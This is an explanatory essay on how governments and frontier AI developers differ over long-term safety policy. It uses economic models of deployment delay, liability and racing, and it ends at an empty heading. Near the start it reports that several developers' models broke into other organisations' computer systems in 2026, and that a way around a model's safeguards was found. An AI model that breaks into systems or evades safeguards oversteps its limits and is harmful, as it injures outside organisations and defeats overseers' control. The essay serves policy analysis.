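# How far governments and AI developers share interests in long-term safety policy

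## The two sides and the three policies in question

Long-term safety policy for artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules and practices meant to prevent severe or irreversible harm from advanced AI systems, including harm that would come years after a system's release. Governments and frontier developers make most of it. Governments write laws, and they test and buy AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, choose what to train, how to check it and when to let others use it; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Both groups say they want safe systems, but they may not want the same policies. This question arises most sharply over three policies: deliberating before steps that are hard to reverse, opening development to outside inspection, and holding models back until developers understand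 the risks.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for common safety rules. Members of the US Congress released two new proposals the same week, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford judged the most comprehensive so far (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

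### Who acts on each side

"Government" covers people who do different jobs and answer to different people. A head of government can act quickly by issuing orders. President Donald Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, and he has favoured "self-policing", the approach behind the voluntary accord he signed with six companies in September. Legislatures can bind companies, but they act slowly and their members want very different things. Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes Representative Ted Lieu's bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of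 the most powerful systems. The Democratic caucus, to which both belong, takes control of both chambers in January 2027, after the midterm elections that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies want capable models for their own work. The US Department of War clashed with Anthropic in early 2026 because the company would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Other government bodies, known as safety institutes, test advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration recently renamed, replacing "AI" with "superintelligence". The American center gets $10 million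 a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the American center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes, so state laws matter more than an outsider might expect. Tam's *United States* lists the main state laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union legislates for its whole market. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that offer the most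 capable general-purpose models there, wherever those companies are based.

A developer, like a government, is made up of several actors. Its leaders make the decisions and most of the public statements. Investors provide money and expect a profit. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion in the share sale before its stock market debut on 19 November 2026. Safety staff test models and study how to control them, and they can change a launch. KTVU reported that in September OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced concerns.

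Other employees have influence mainly because companies compete to hire them. By his own account, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, who quotes Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates name the practice because they think it will get them the job.

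Cloud companies don't fit neatly on either side. Amazon Web Services reportedly warned US officials in mid-2026 about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5. The government then temporarily restricted access to the model, although Anthropic said the problem was limited.

### Deliberation, oversight and delayed deployment

Deliberation means taking time for public or expert reasoning before a step that is hard to reverse. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force's report will inform federal policy, but this deliberation is limited because developers have kept building more advanced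 models in the meantime. In a stricter version, the public would debate whether to build superintelligence at all before anyone could build it.

Oversight means inspection of a developer's models and practices by someone the developer does not control, who may or may not have power to order changes. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day arrangement under which the US government can examine a frontier model before release. The arrangement formally gives the government no veto, but the distinction between inspection and a veto may be less clear in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the administration's arrangements a de facto licensing system. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains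 hidden* appeared in September.

Delayed deployment means holding back the training, internal use or release of a model until it meets stated safety conditions. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and what people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The definition covers the period before release because a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as happened in the break-ins of 2026.

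An actor can support one of these policies and resist another. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, wants candid exchange between government and companies so that officials know about each new step. He is also considering mandatory incident reports. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) covers an interview in which he said he does not want to hold developers back. So he favours deliberation and some oversight, and is at best unenthusiastic about delay. A claim that "the government" or "the industry" supports safety therefore conveys very little unless it names the policy.

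### Interest, belief and position

An actor's interest is what it stands to gain or lose, its belief is what it thinks is true, and its position is what it says or votes for. People often infer one from another, and they are often wrong.

Amodei's position is that the law should block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He believes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His interests are mixed. He leads a company with new public shareholders, who gain when it sells more. He also gains if customers and recruits think Anthropic is the careful choice, and like everyone else he loses if AI causes a catastrophe. Someone who knew only these interests could predict that he would oppose his proposed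 law about as easily as that he would support it.

Of positions, interests and beliefs, positions are the easiest to observe because actors publish them. Outsiders can partly reconstruct interests from accounts, contracts and election results. Beliefs are the hardest to determine because an actor can gain by claiming a belief it does not hold.

### Why two actors may back different policies

One reason the interests of governments and AI developers can differ is that they stand to gain and lose different things. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, illustrate this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a brake fault. A brake failure can injure the driver, who is a customer, but also pedestrians, who are not. Economists call harm to such outsiders a negative externality, and a company that does not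 have to pay for it will spend too little on preventing it. Buyers of AI can also seldom judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot reward the safer one.

They may also disagree about whether the risk can be reduced, even if they agree on its size. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared the attempt to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four, but he rejects the idea that the odds are fixed, like those of dice. If careful work can shrink the risk, a delay gives time for that work. If the odds are close to fixed, a short delay only postpones the danger, and a ban looks more sensible.

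Time horizons also differ within each side. Askell and colleagues argue that a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has reason to build safely now, since it would lose their trust after an accident. A company that needs its next funding round has less reason to do so. A politician facing an election in two years may discount a harm ten years away, while a career official in the same government may not.

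Finally, an actor may want a policy but be unable to adopt it alone. Askell and colleagues call responsible development a collective action problem because each company might prefer that all of them take more care, but fear losing ground if it goes first. Governments face similar limits. A state legislature cannot bind a developer abroad, and a president who wants a licensing law needs Congress to pass one.

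A little arithmetic keeps these reasons apart. Suppose an actor is deciding whether to support a compulsory hold on new models. It will do so when

*p* × *h* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of an accident that the hold would prevent, *h* is the harm the actor counts, *d* is the weight it gives to harm that far in the future, and *c* is what the hold costs it, given what everyone else is doing.

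Suppose a ministry proposes a law requiring three months of outside testing before each release. It thinks the next model has a 1% chance of causing an accident in fifteen years that would cost society $500 billion, and that the tests would catch the fault. The ministry does not discount future harm, so it values the testing at $5 billion, compared with $2 billion in delayed sales. A hypothetical developer called Larch opposes the law, and could have any of four reasons for doing so.

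| Why Larch opposes the hold | Chance of accident | Harm it counts | Value of the hold | Cost of the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would pay for only a tenth of the damage | 1% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| It thinks the accident much less likely | 0.1% | $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| It discounts future losses by 15% a year | 1% | $500 billion | about $0.6 billion | $2 billion |
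| A foreign rival, outside the law, would take its customers | 1% | $500 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion |

All four versions of Larch could issue the same press release, but they would respond to different remedies. Full liability would win over the Larch that pays for only a tenth of the damage, while the Larch that thinks the accident unlikely would need to see evidence instead. The Larch with a foreign rival disagrees with the ministry only about the law's reach, and would back the hold if it bound the rival too. Real cases mix these motives, and nobody knows the actual figures. The same arithmetic applies when a ministry opposes a hold that a developer wants, perhaps because the ministry counts only harm to its own citizens or fears a rival state.

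### Two simple views

A common view is that companies seek profit and governments protect the public, and there are good reasons for it. Safety work takes a developer time and money, much of the possible harm would fall on people who are not its customers, and the investors who pay for its computers want a return. Amodei warned in his September essay that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Governments answer to voters, and 64% of Americans told an AP-NORC poll in September that AI was developing too fast. Governments also regulate safety in other industries. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that every manufacturer must meet. Still, Askell and colleagues, whose analysis supports much of this view, treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case and do not find it plausible. They add that treating companies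 as purely profit-driven can make them more so.

The reverse view holds that governments are poor stewards of long-term risk. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live outside any one country's borders, and many are not yet born, so they have no vote in its next election. Small, well-organised groups can also get attention from governments that future generations cannot. Governments also want powerful AI for their armed forces. The usual precedent is nuclear technology, where states regulated civilian reactors tightly while competing to build weapons that could destroy whole cities. On this view, the American safety institute's small budget is unsurprising, and the people most likely to take the long-term danger seriously are those who have worked on it for years, some of whom now run or staff the developers. But a government can buy military AI and restrict commercial models at the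 same time, so its military demand does not settle whether it should impose those restrictions. Governments' neglect of long-term risk also does not prove that companies give it more weight.

How an actor behaves when a policy would hurt its interests is stronger evidence than what it says. Evidence for the common view would include developers dropping their safety commitments as rivals caught up, or lobbying against binding versions of rules they had praised, and governments imposing rules at real expense to a favoured industry. A developer giving up substantial revenue without being ordered to would be evidence against it. Anthropic's six-week delay may be an example, but it was short, and outsiders cannot yet tell what it cost.

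Evidence for the reverse view would include officials pressing a developer to supply a system it thought unsafe, or hiding safety test results. A government holding back a valuable model, even though this hurt its own industry, would be evidence against it. The restriction on Fable 5 looks like such a case, since Anthropic had judged the model ready for release. But the officials gave no public evidence for their concern, so it is hard to say whether they were motivated by long-term safety or something more immediate.

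Some conduct fits both views. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for example, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. A sceptic can read this as a large company's attempt to write rules that smaller rivals will struggle to meet, while a sympathiser can read it as a request from a company that would fall behind its competitors if it were careful alone. To judge between these readings, it would help to know whether OpenAI kept supporting such standards once a bill set them out in a form that cost OpenAI more than its competitors.

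## How long each side would wait before deployment

Even if a developer has no rivals, it can want to test a finished model for a longer or shorter time before release than a government with the power to set the date would. They would choose the same delay if they agreed on how likely the model was to cause a disaster and how quickly testing reduced that chance, and if a disaster was equally bad for each relative to another month without the model. Rivals change the calculation because the danger also depends on market structure, as Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026).

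### A small model of delay

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Each month of waiting costs an actor *b*, and a disaster after release would cost it *L*. The chance of disaster is *p*₀ if the release happens today, and *t* months of testing lower it to *p*₀ × e^(−*kt*), where *k* measures how fast testing works. The actor therefore expects to lose

*b* × *t* + *p*₀ × e^(−*kt*) × *L*

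It should keep testing for as long as a little more testing saves more in expected losses than it costs. Setting the two equal gives the best delay:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln(*k* × *p*₀ × *L* / *b*)

If the answer is negative, the actor should release at once.

The stakes affect the preferred delay only through the ratio *L*/*b*, the number of months of delay that would cost as much as the disaster. A firm that would lose $12 billion in a disaster and $200 million from each month's delay has a ratio of 60 months, and so does a firm with a hundred times as much at stake on both counts. A government doesn't necessarily want a longer delay than a company, even though the public would lose much more in a catastrophe, because the public may also lose more from waiting.

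In the table, *k* is 0.5 a month, which means that each month of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk.

| Actor | Chance of disaster if released today | *L*/*b* | Best delay | Chance of disaster at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1% | 60 months | none | 1% |
| Government | 1% | 600 months | 2.2 months | 0.33% |
| Government that puts twice the price on delay | 1% | 300 months | 0.8 months | 0.67% |
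| Firm that thinks disaster ten times as likely | 10% | 60 months | 2.2 months | 3.3% |

The worried firm and the first government would ask for the same delay, so their positions alone would not show whether interests or beliefs led each of them to want it. If new evidence convinced the firm that the initial risk was really 1%, it would deploy immediately, but the government would still want to wait 2.2 months.

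The same problem arises with real delays. Suppose that Anthropic's six-week postponement were the best delay for a company in this model, with *k* at 0.5. Then *p*₀ × *L*/*b* would be about four months. A 1% chance of disaster and a ratio of 400 months would produce that figure, but so would a 10% chance and a ratio of 40. (Anthropic postponed training, not release, so the fit is loose anyway.)

The model's weakest assumption is that waiting reliably makes a system safer. This assumption is common; *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, describes a race in which the chance of a well-aligned system rises with the time spent on safety research before deployment. But if *k* is close to zero, the formula gives no delay, however frightening the system, because the extra months would achieve almost nothing. Someone who thinks *k* is that low and still fears the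 system should want to cancel it, an option the formula leaves out.

### Losses the company would not pay

Suppose a firm would bear a share *s* of the public's loss in a disaster and receive a share *r* of the public's gain from earlier release. Its ratio of loss to gain is then *s*/*r* times the government's. If the shares are equal, the firm and the government want the same delay, even if both shares are tiny. If *s* is smaller than *r*, the firm wants to release sooner, and the difference is (1/*k*) × ln(*r*/*s*) as long as both want some delay. A firm that receives 20% of the gain and bears 5% of the loss would stop testing 2.8 months before the government wanted it to.

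Limited liability is one reason to expect *s* to be small. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a company can pay damages only until its assets run out. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets would not cover what it might owe.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion. Nine out of ten possible accidents would do $10 billion of damage, and the tenth would do $2 trillion. The average accident would cost society $209 billion but the company only $19 billion, because in the worst case the company would pay its $100 billion and close. The $190 billion difference comes entirely from that rare worst case. If the worst case did $20 trillion of damage instead, the average cost to the company would still be $19 billion.

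Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, argues that liability after the event works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But full liability works as a remedy only if the company can pay, so the case for it is weakest for accidents whose damages exceed the company's assets.

Insurance could fill some of the gap, since an insurer with a large sum at risk has reason to inspect the developer and to charge more for careless practices. However, policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, as Trout notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). A company may also expect the government to rescue it or compensate victims, which would further cut its share of the loss. Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because it has less to lose from an accident. Trout proposes legally requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally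 through a single specialised insurer that they would own together. He doubts that such an insurer would appear without government intervention. Trout works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research.

Trout sees less need for this kind of discipline when the victims are customers, because companies that sell them dangerous products already lose business. Outsiders, like the pedestrians in the brake-fault example, can't punish a company by buying elsewhere.

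### Why private adoption can be too fast

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the standard economic account of the gap between what is best for firms and what is best for society. In its model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new one will turn out to have very harmful uses. Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that it won't. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back.

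For a sector that both technologies suit equally well, society should adopt the new one when

*Q*_N − *Q*_O > *μλη* × [*Q*_O/(*ρ* − *g*_O) + (*δ* − 1) × *Q*_N/(*ρ* − *g*_N)]

The left side is the sector's gain today from using the new technology, of quality *Q*_N, instead of the old one, of quality *Q*_O. The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the current belief that a disaster is coming (*μ*), the rate at which it would arrive (*λ*), the chance of being unable to switch back (*η*) and the value of what the sector would lose from then on. The growth rates for the old and new technologies are *g*_O and *g*_N, the discount rate is *ρ*, and *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output.

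A private firm makes the same calculation, except that it replaces *δ* with *γ*, the damage it would suffer itself, which is usually smaller than *δ* and never larger. A smaller *γ* makes the right side smaller, so the firm adopts earlier. A tax on using the technology could close the gap if it equalled the expected damage the firm ignores, *μλη* × (*δ* − *γ*) × *Q*_N/(*ρ* − *g*_N).

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually occur and, if it does, an average wait of 20 years. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%. To show how firms would behave, they set private damage at the square root of social damage. Their formulas then imply that after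 30 years firms would be using the new technology in about 92% of sectors, whereas the best share for society is 29%.

If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, the best adoption path is slower, taking almost 60 years, because in the model a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total, so a few years' delay loses relatively little.

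The decades-long delays in these results depend on the assumption that the only way to learn about the danger is to wait for a disaster that would take 20 years on average to appear. If testing could reveal the danger in months, the best delay would be far shorter, so these figures shouldn't be taken as advice about AI. The result that firms move too fast is more robust, but it follows partly from Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that each firm keeps everything its sector produces. In the terms used above, *r* is 100%, so the firm can never be the more patient side.

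### When the government would wait less

A developer receives only part of the benefit of its models. Customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it, and other people may benefit without paying the developer, for instance from a cheaper medicine that a model helped discover.

Suppose that a new model would bring the public $2 billion of benefits a month, of which the developer would receive $200 million. A disaster would cost the public $600 billion and would destroy the developer, which is worth $120 billion. The developer's loss would equal 600 months of its benefits, while the public's would equal 300 months. With the same beliefs about the risk, the developer would test for 2.2 months and the government would want it to stop after 0.8 months. Limited liability caps the developer's loss, but the cap is high compared with what it earns from releasing a month earlier. A government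 wants less delay than a firm whenever the firm's share of the loss would exceed its share of the gain, which is more likely when the firm is valuable and its products do a lot of good that it can't charge for. A ministry that wants the model for its own forces has a further reason to hurry. A start-up with few assets has much less reason to wait than a valuable firm.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how large the public's side of the gain might be. He imagines an AI that raises the growth rate to *g* but brings a chance *δ* of human extinction for each year of use. (His *δ* is a probability, unlike Acemoglu and Lensman's.) Society should keep using it until

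*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States the ratio is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. If AI brought 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, *g*/*δ* would be 10, and people should accept some of the risk. At a 2% annual risk it would be 5, and they should stop immediately. Jones says that he made these risk figures up.

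How long to keep using AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best choice in Jones's model is 40 years of use, with a 55-fold rise in consumption and a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a standard alternative, in which each doubling adds less than the last and wellbeing has an upper limit, the best choice is four and a half years, with a 4% risk. People with low incomes gain more from growth, so they would accept more danger than the rich. The public therefore has no single preferred delay, and a poor country's government might want a shorter one than a rich country's.

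Longer life raises the acceptable risk of extinction much more than higher income does. In a second version of the model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the technology. Under the more cautious view of income, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, it should accept up to 29%. In a country of 300 million people, halving the death rate would prevent 125,000 deaths a month. A developer could charge for only a fraction of that benefit, but it might be a health minister's main concern.

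Still, these cutoffs assume that the only alternative to using the AI is never using it. Because a delay only postpones the cures that extinction would prevent, a society willing to accept a 29% risk might still prefer to wait a year if that cut the risk to 15%. Jones notes in his conclusion that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. An extension of his work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause. After a correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error, its results showed that some pause was best in certain cases.

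### When waiting does not lower the total risk

Waiting loses money and delays benefits, but it may also be dangerous in itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if the world already has risky technologies, halting development means living with them for longer. Further development can produce solutions to those risks, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Slowing growth below that rate would reduce both income and safety.

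The small model can include this effect. Suppose the world faces a 0.1% chance of disaster every month until the new model is released, perhaps because the new model would find and repair weaknesses in essential software. The government would then wait 1.3 months instead of 2.2. If the monthly danger is 0.5%, even someone who cares only about avoiding disaster should release at once, because testing never removes risk faster than that.

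How strongly this counts against an AI pause depends on what the pause stops. In a 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner considered accelerating all technology together, and acknowledged that this could raise the total risk if policy failed badly or if speed itself added to the danger. A pause that halts work on more capable models while safety research continues differs from slowing all technology, because it could let safety research get further before the danger arrives.

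Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a pause of this kind. He distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of taking the next step in capability, which is the same whether the step is fast or slow. Slowing down without learning anything therefore adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. The value of a month's pause, in his notation, is

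*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, *A* is the total danger still ahead and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model for that month.

Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose judgments include a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. He fits *m* so that a month of safety research at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger. Under these assumptions, a pause at the start is clearly worthwhile, but from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little later danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. A 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If stronger models made safety research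 three times as productive and half of the early knowledge became obsolete, the best time to begin the pause would move to about month nine.

These figures are calculated from assumptions, and Gan doesn't claim to have measured the productivity of safety research. His pause looks so valuable largely because it starts from a 75% risk of catastrophe, while the surveys of AI researchers he cites have median forecasts of 5% to 10%. The results also depend heavily on the productivity figure. If testing in the small model removed only 8.3% of the remaining risk each month, the government with a ratio of 600 and a 1% initial risk would deploy immediately, because each month of waiting would prevent only about half as much loss as it caused.

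His results also show why a company and a government might disagree about a plan that both thought would work. In one plan, the developer spends a year on safety research and then resumes development, with all its spare computing power still going to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, even if safety research turns out to be only about 70% as productive as Gan's main estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. A government that looks five years ahead might think the plan well worth that loss, but a company that has to repay its lenders within two years might not survive it.

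How much is lost by waiting also depends partly on who has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. It counts both the harm that builds up before release and the benefits lost, and it includes the case where selected defenders, such as security teams, receive the system early. If defenders can use a system during the delay, a government has less reason to hurry the public release.

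### A limit that does not depend on the motive

When a government wants a longer delay than a developer does, it may not know whether they disagree because of different interests or different information. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, argue that the government can still set a sensible rule. In their model, people learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by letting time pass. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it may also care too little about harm or receive too much of the gain. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows, and sets that as the maximum. It raises the maximum as reassuring evidence arrives.

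Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the biases they consider. A firm that goes more slowly than the limit does so to keep its options open, which also benefits the public. They also prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later for a better one.

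The proof considers only biases that push the firm towards taking too much risk. It does not cover a developer that waits too long because it would bear most of the loss and receive little of the gain, and a speed limit cannot make such a developer release anything. A government that wanted an earlier release would have to reduce the developer's risk or increase its reward, for example by promising to buy the model or by covering part of the developer's liability. Covering liability would also give the developer less reason to test.

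## Why developers who want to slow down may still race

A developer that slows down alone risks losing ground to its rivals. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

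Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In an earlier model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), developers make a single decision, and the wish to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, so one firm's caution can make caution more worthwhile for the other.

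### A race between two firms

In the model, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (the fastest possible pace). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so pausing does not reduce it. Safety, which stands for alignment research and institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 that neither firm can increase.

There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Beyond that level, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance of disaster in each unit of time. The hazard may jump as soon as capability moves ahead of safety, and it may keep rising as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Even during a pause, a model that is ahead of safety remains dangerous until safety catches up.

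If a firm has capability *A*ᵢ and its rival has *A*ⱼ, the firm's profit at that moment is

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ)

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. They assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more if both advance equally. They also assume that development costs nothing and that the firms ignore harm to anyone else, but they note that firms that took some of that harm into account would find it easier to slow down.

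### When slowing down together pays

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with safety, and the hazard is a constant *λ*₀ whenever capability is ahead. If both firms advance at exactly the speed of safety, they face no danger and their profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*). With a discount rate of *r* and a starting profit of 1, each firm's future profits are worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

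If both race, profits grow at the full rate *α* − *β*, but at every moment the firms may lose everything. That risk reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth

1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*₀)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which means that

*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*₀

The discount rate cancels, leaving

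*λ*₀ ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, and the left side is the danger they avoid.

If *α* − *β* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, with time measured in years, pacing halves profit growth from 20% to 10% a year. It is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 0.10 a year, which means about a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year of racing. The discount rate must be above 0.2, because otherwise profits from a race without danger would have infinite value.

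### Why both may race anyway

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer, but each firm can choose only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. In one equilibrium, both firms race whatever happens. In the other, firms that are level with each other and with safety advance at the same speed as safety. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the firm in front chooses the best time to wait for its rival.

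They find that if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing from a level start is not. Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. (These cutoffs also work for a hazard that rises with the gap, once it is converted into the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

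The upper cutoff is higher because slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. A leading firm that slows to the pace of safety progress while its rival races gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If the rival slowed down too, the firm would get (1 − *g*)*β* of that back, because the rival's progress would take less of its business. A firm level with a racing rival is in an even worse position. Its restraint does not reduce the danger at all, because the rival's model creates the same hazard for both firms.

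The table uses a discount rate of 0.3, with *α* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.3, so the difference is still 0.2. The cutoffs are then 0.10 and 0.25.

| Hazard a year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

At a hazard of 0.15, each firm would be 25% better off if both paced themselves, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leading firm's profits are worth 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is less than 2%, but a profit-maximising firm would still reject the slowdown.

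Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But safety research alone may not be enough. If the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed.

Firms may also prefer to keep racing if capability is already far ahead of safety, because a pause would then mean flat profits and continuing danger until safety catches up. With the numbers in the table and a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms would accept a joint pause only if safety could catch up within about a year. Developers who wait too long to slow down may therefore lose their commercial reason to do so, even though the danger is as great as before.

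### A rule that firms would not adopt alone

A firm in the middle range has reason to support a law that limits both firms to the speed that safety requires, even while it races at full speed. If its government wants the same law, the two share an interest in passing it. Racing in the meantime does not show that the firm's support is insincere, because slowing down alone would cost it money and might not make anyone safer.

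At a hazard of 0.05, the law would make both firms poorer, so they would have reason to oppose it. But racing at that hazard carries a 39% chance of disaster within ten years, and a government that counted the harm to everyone else could easily want the law. The same conflict over unpaid losses arose in the single-firm case, and stopping the race doesn't resolve it. Whether developers want a common limit therefore depends on how large they think the hazard is.

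The model makes such a law look simpler than it would be. It has only two firms, and both know the size of the hazard and the exact level of safety, which nobody can measure for real systems. With five developers, one that doubts the danger could start a race that the other four would rather avoid. This makes a binding rule more useful, but its terms harder to agree on.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

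Pacing works only if each firm soon notices when the other speeds up, but developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn of the model only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly starts to race then gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react, and the rival cannot close the gap by racing in response.

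Firms will not pace together if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, however short the lag is, but they can if it is above the upper cutoff, however long the lag is. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is shorter than a limit. With the numbers used above, that limit is about 22 months for a hazard of 0.15, but only about four months for a hazard of 0.11. When firms gain less from pacing, a secret lead is more tempting, so each needs to know sooner what the other has built.

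Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent tester with access close to an employee's, could shorten or remove the lag. This gives a developer a commercial reason to accept oversight, as long as its rivals accept it too. But oversight discourages a secret race only if those rivals learn what the evaluator finds, and competition authorities don't like competitors to share information about unreleased products.

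### Antitrust law and the waiver dispute

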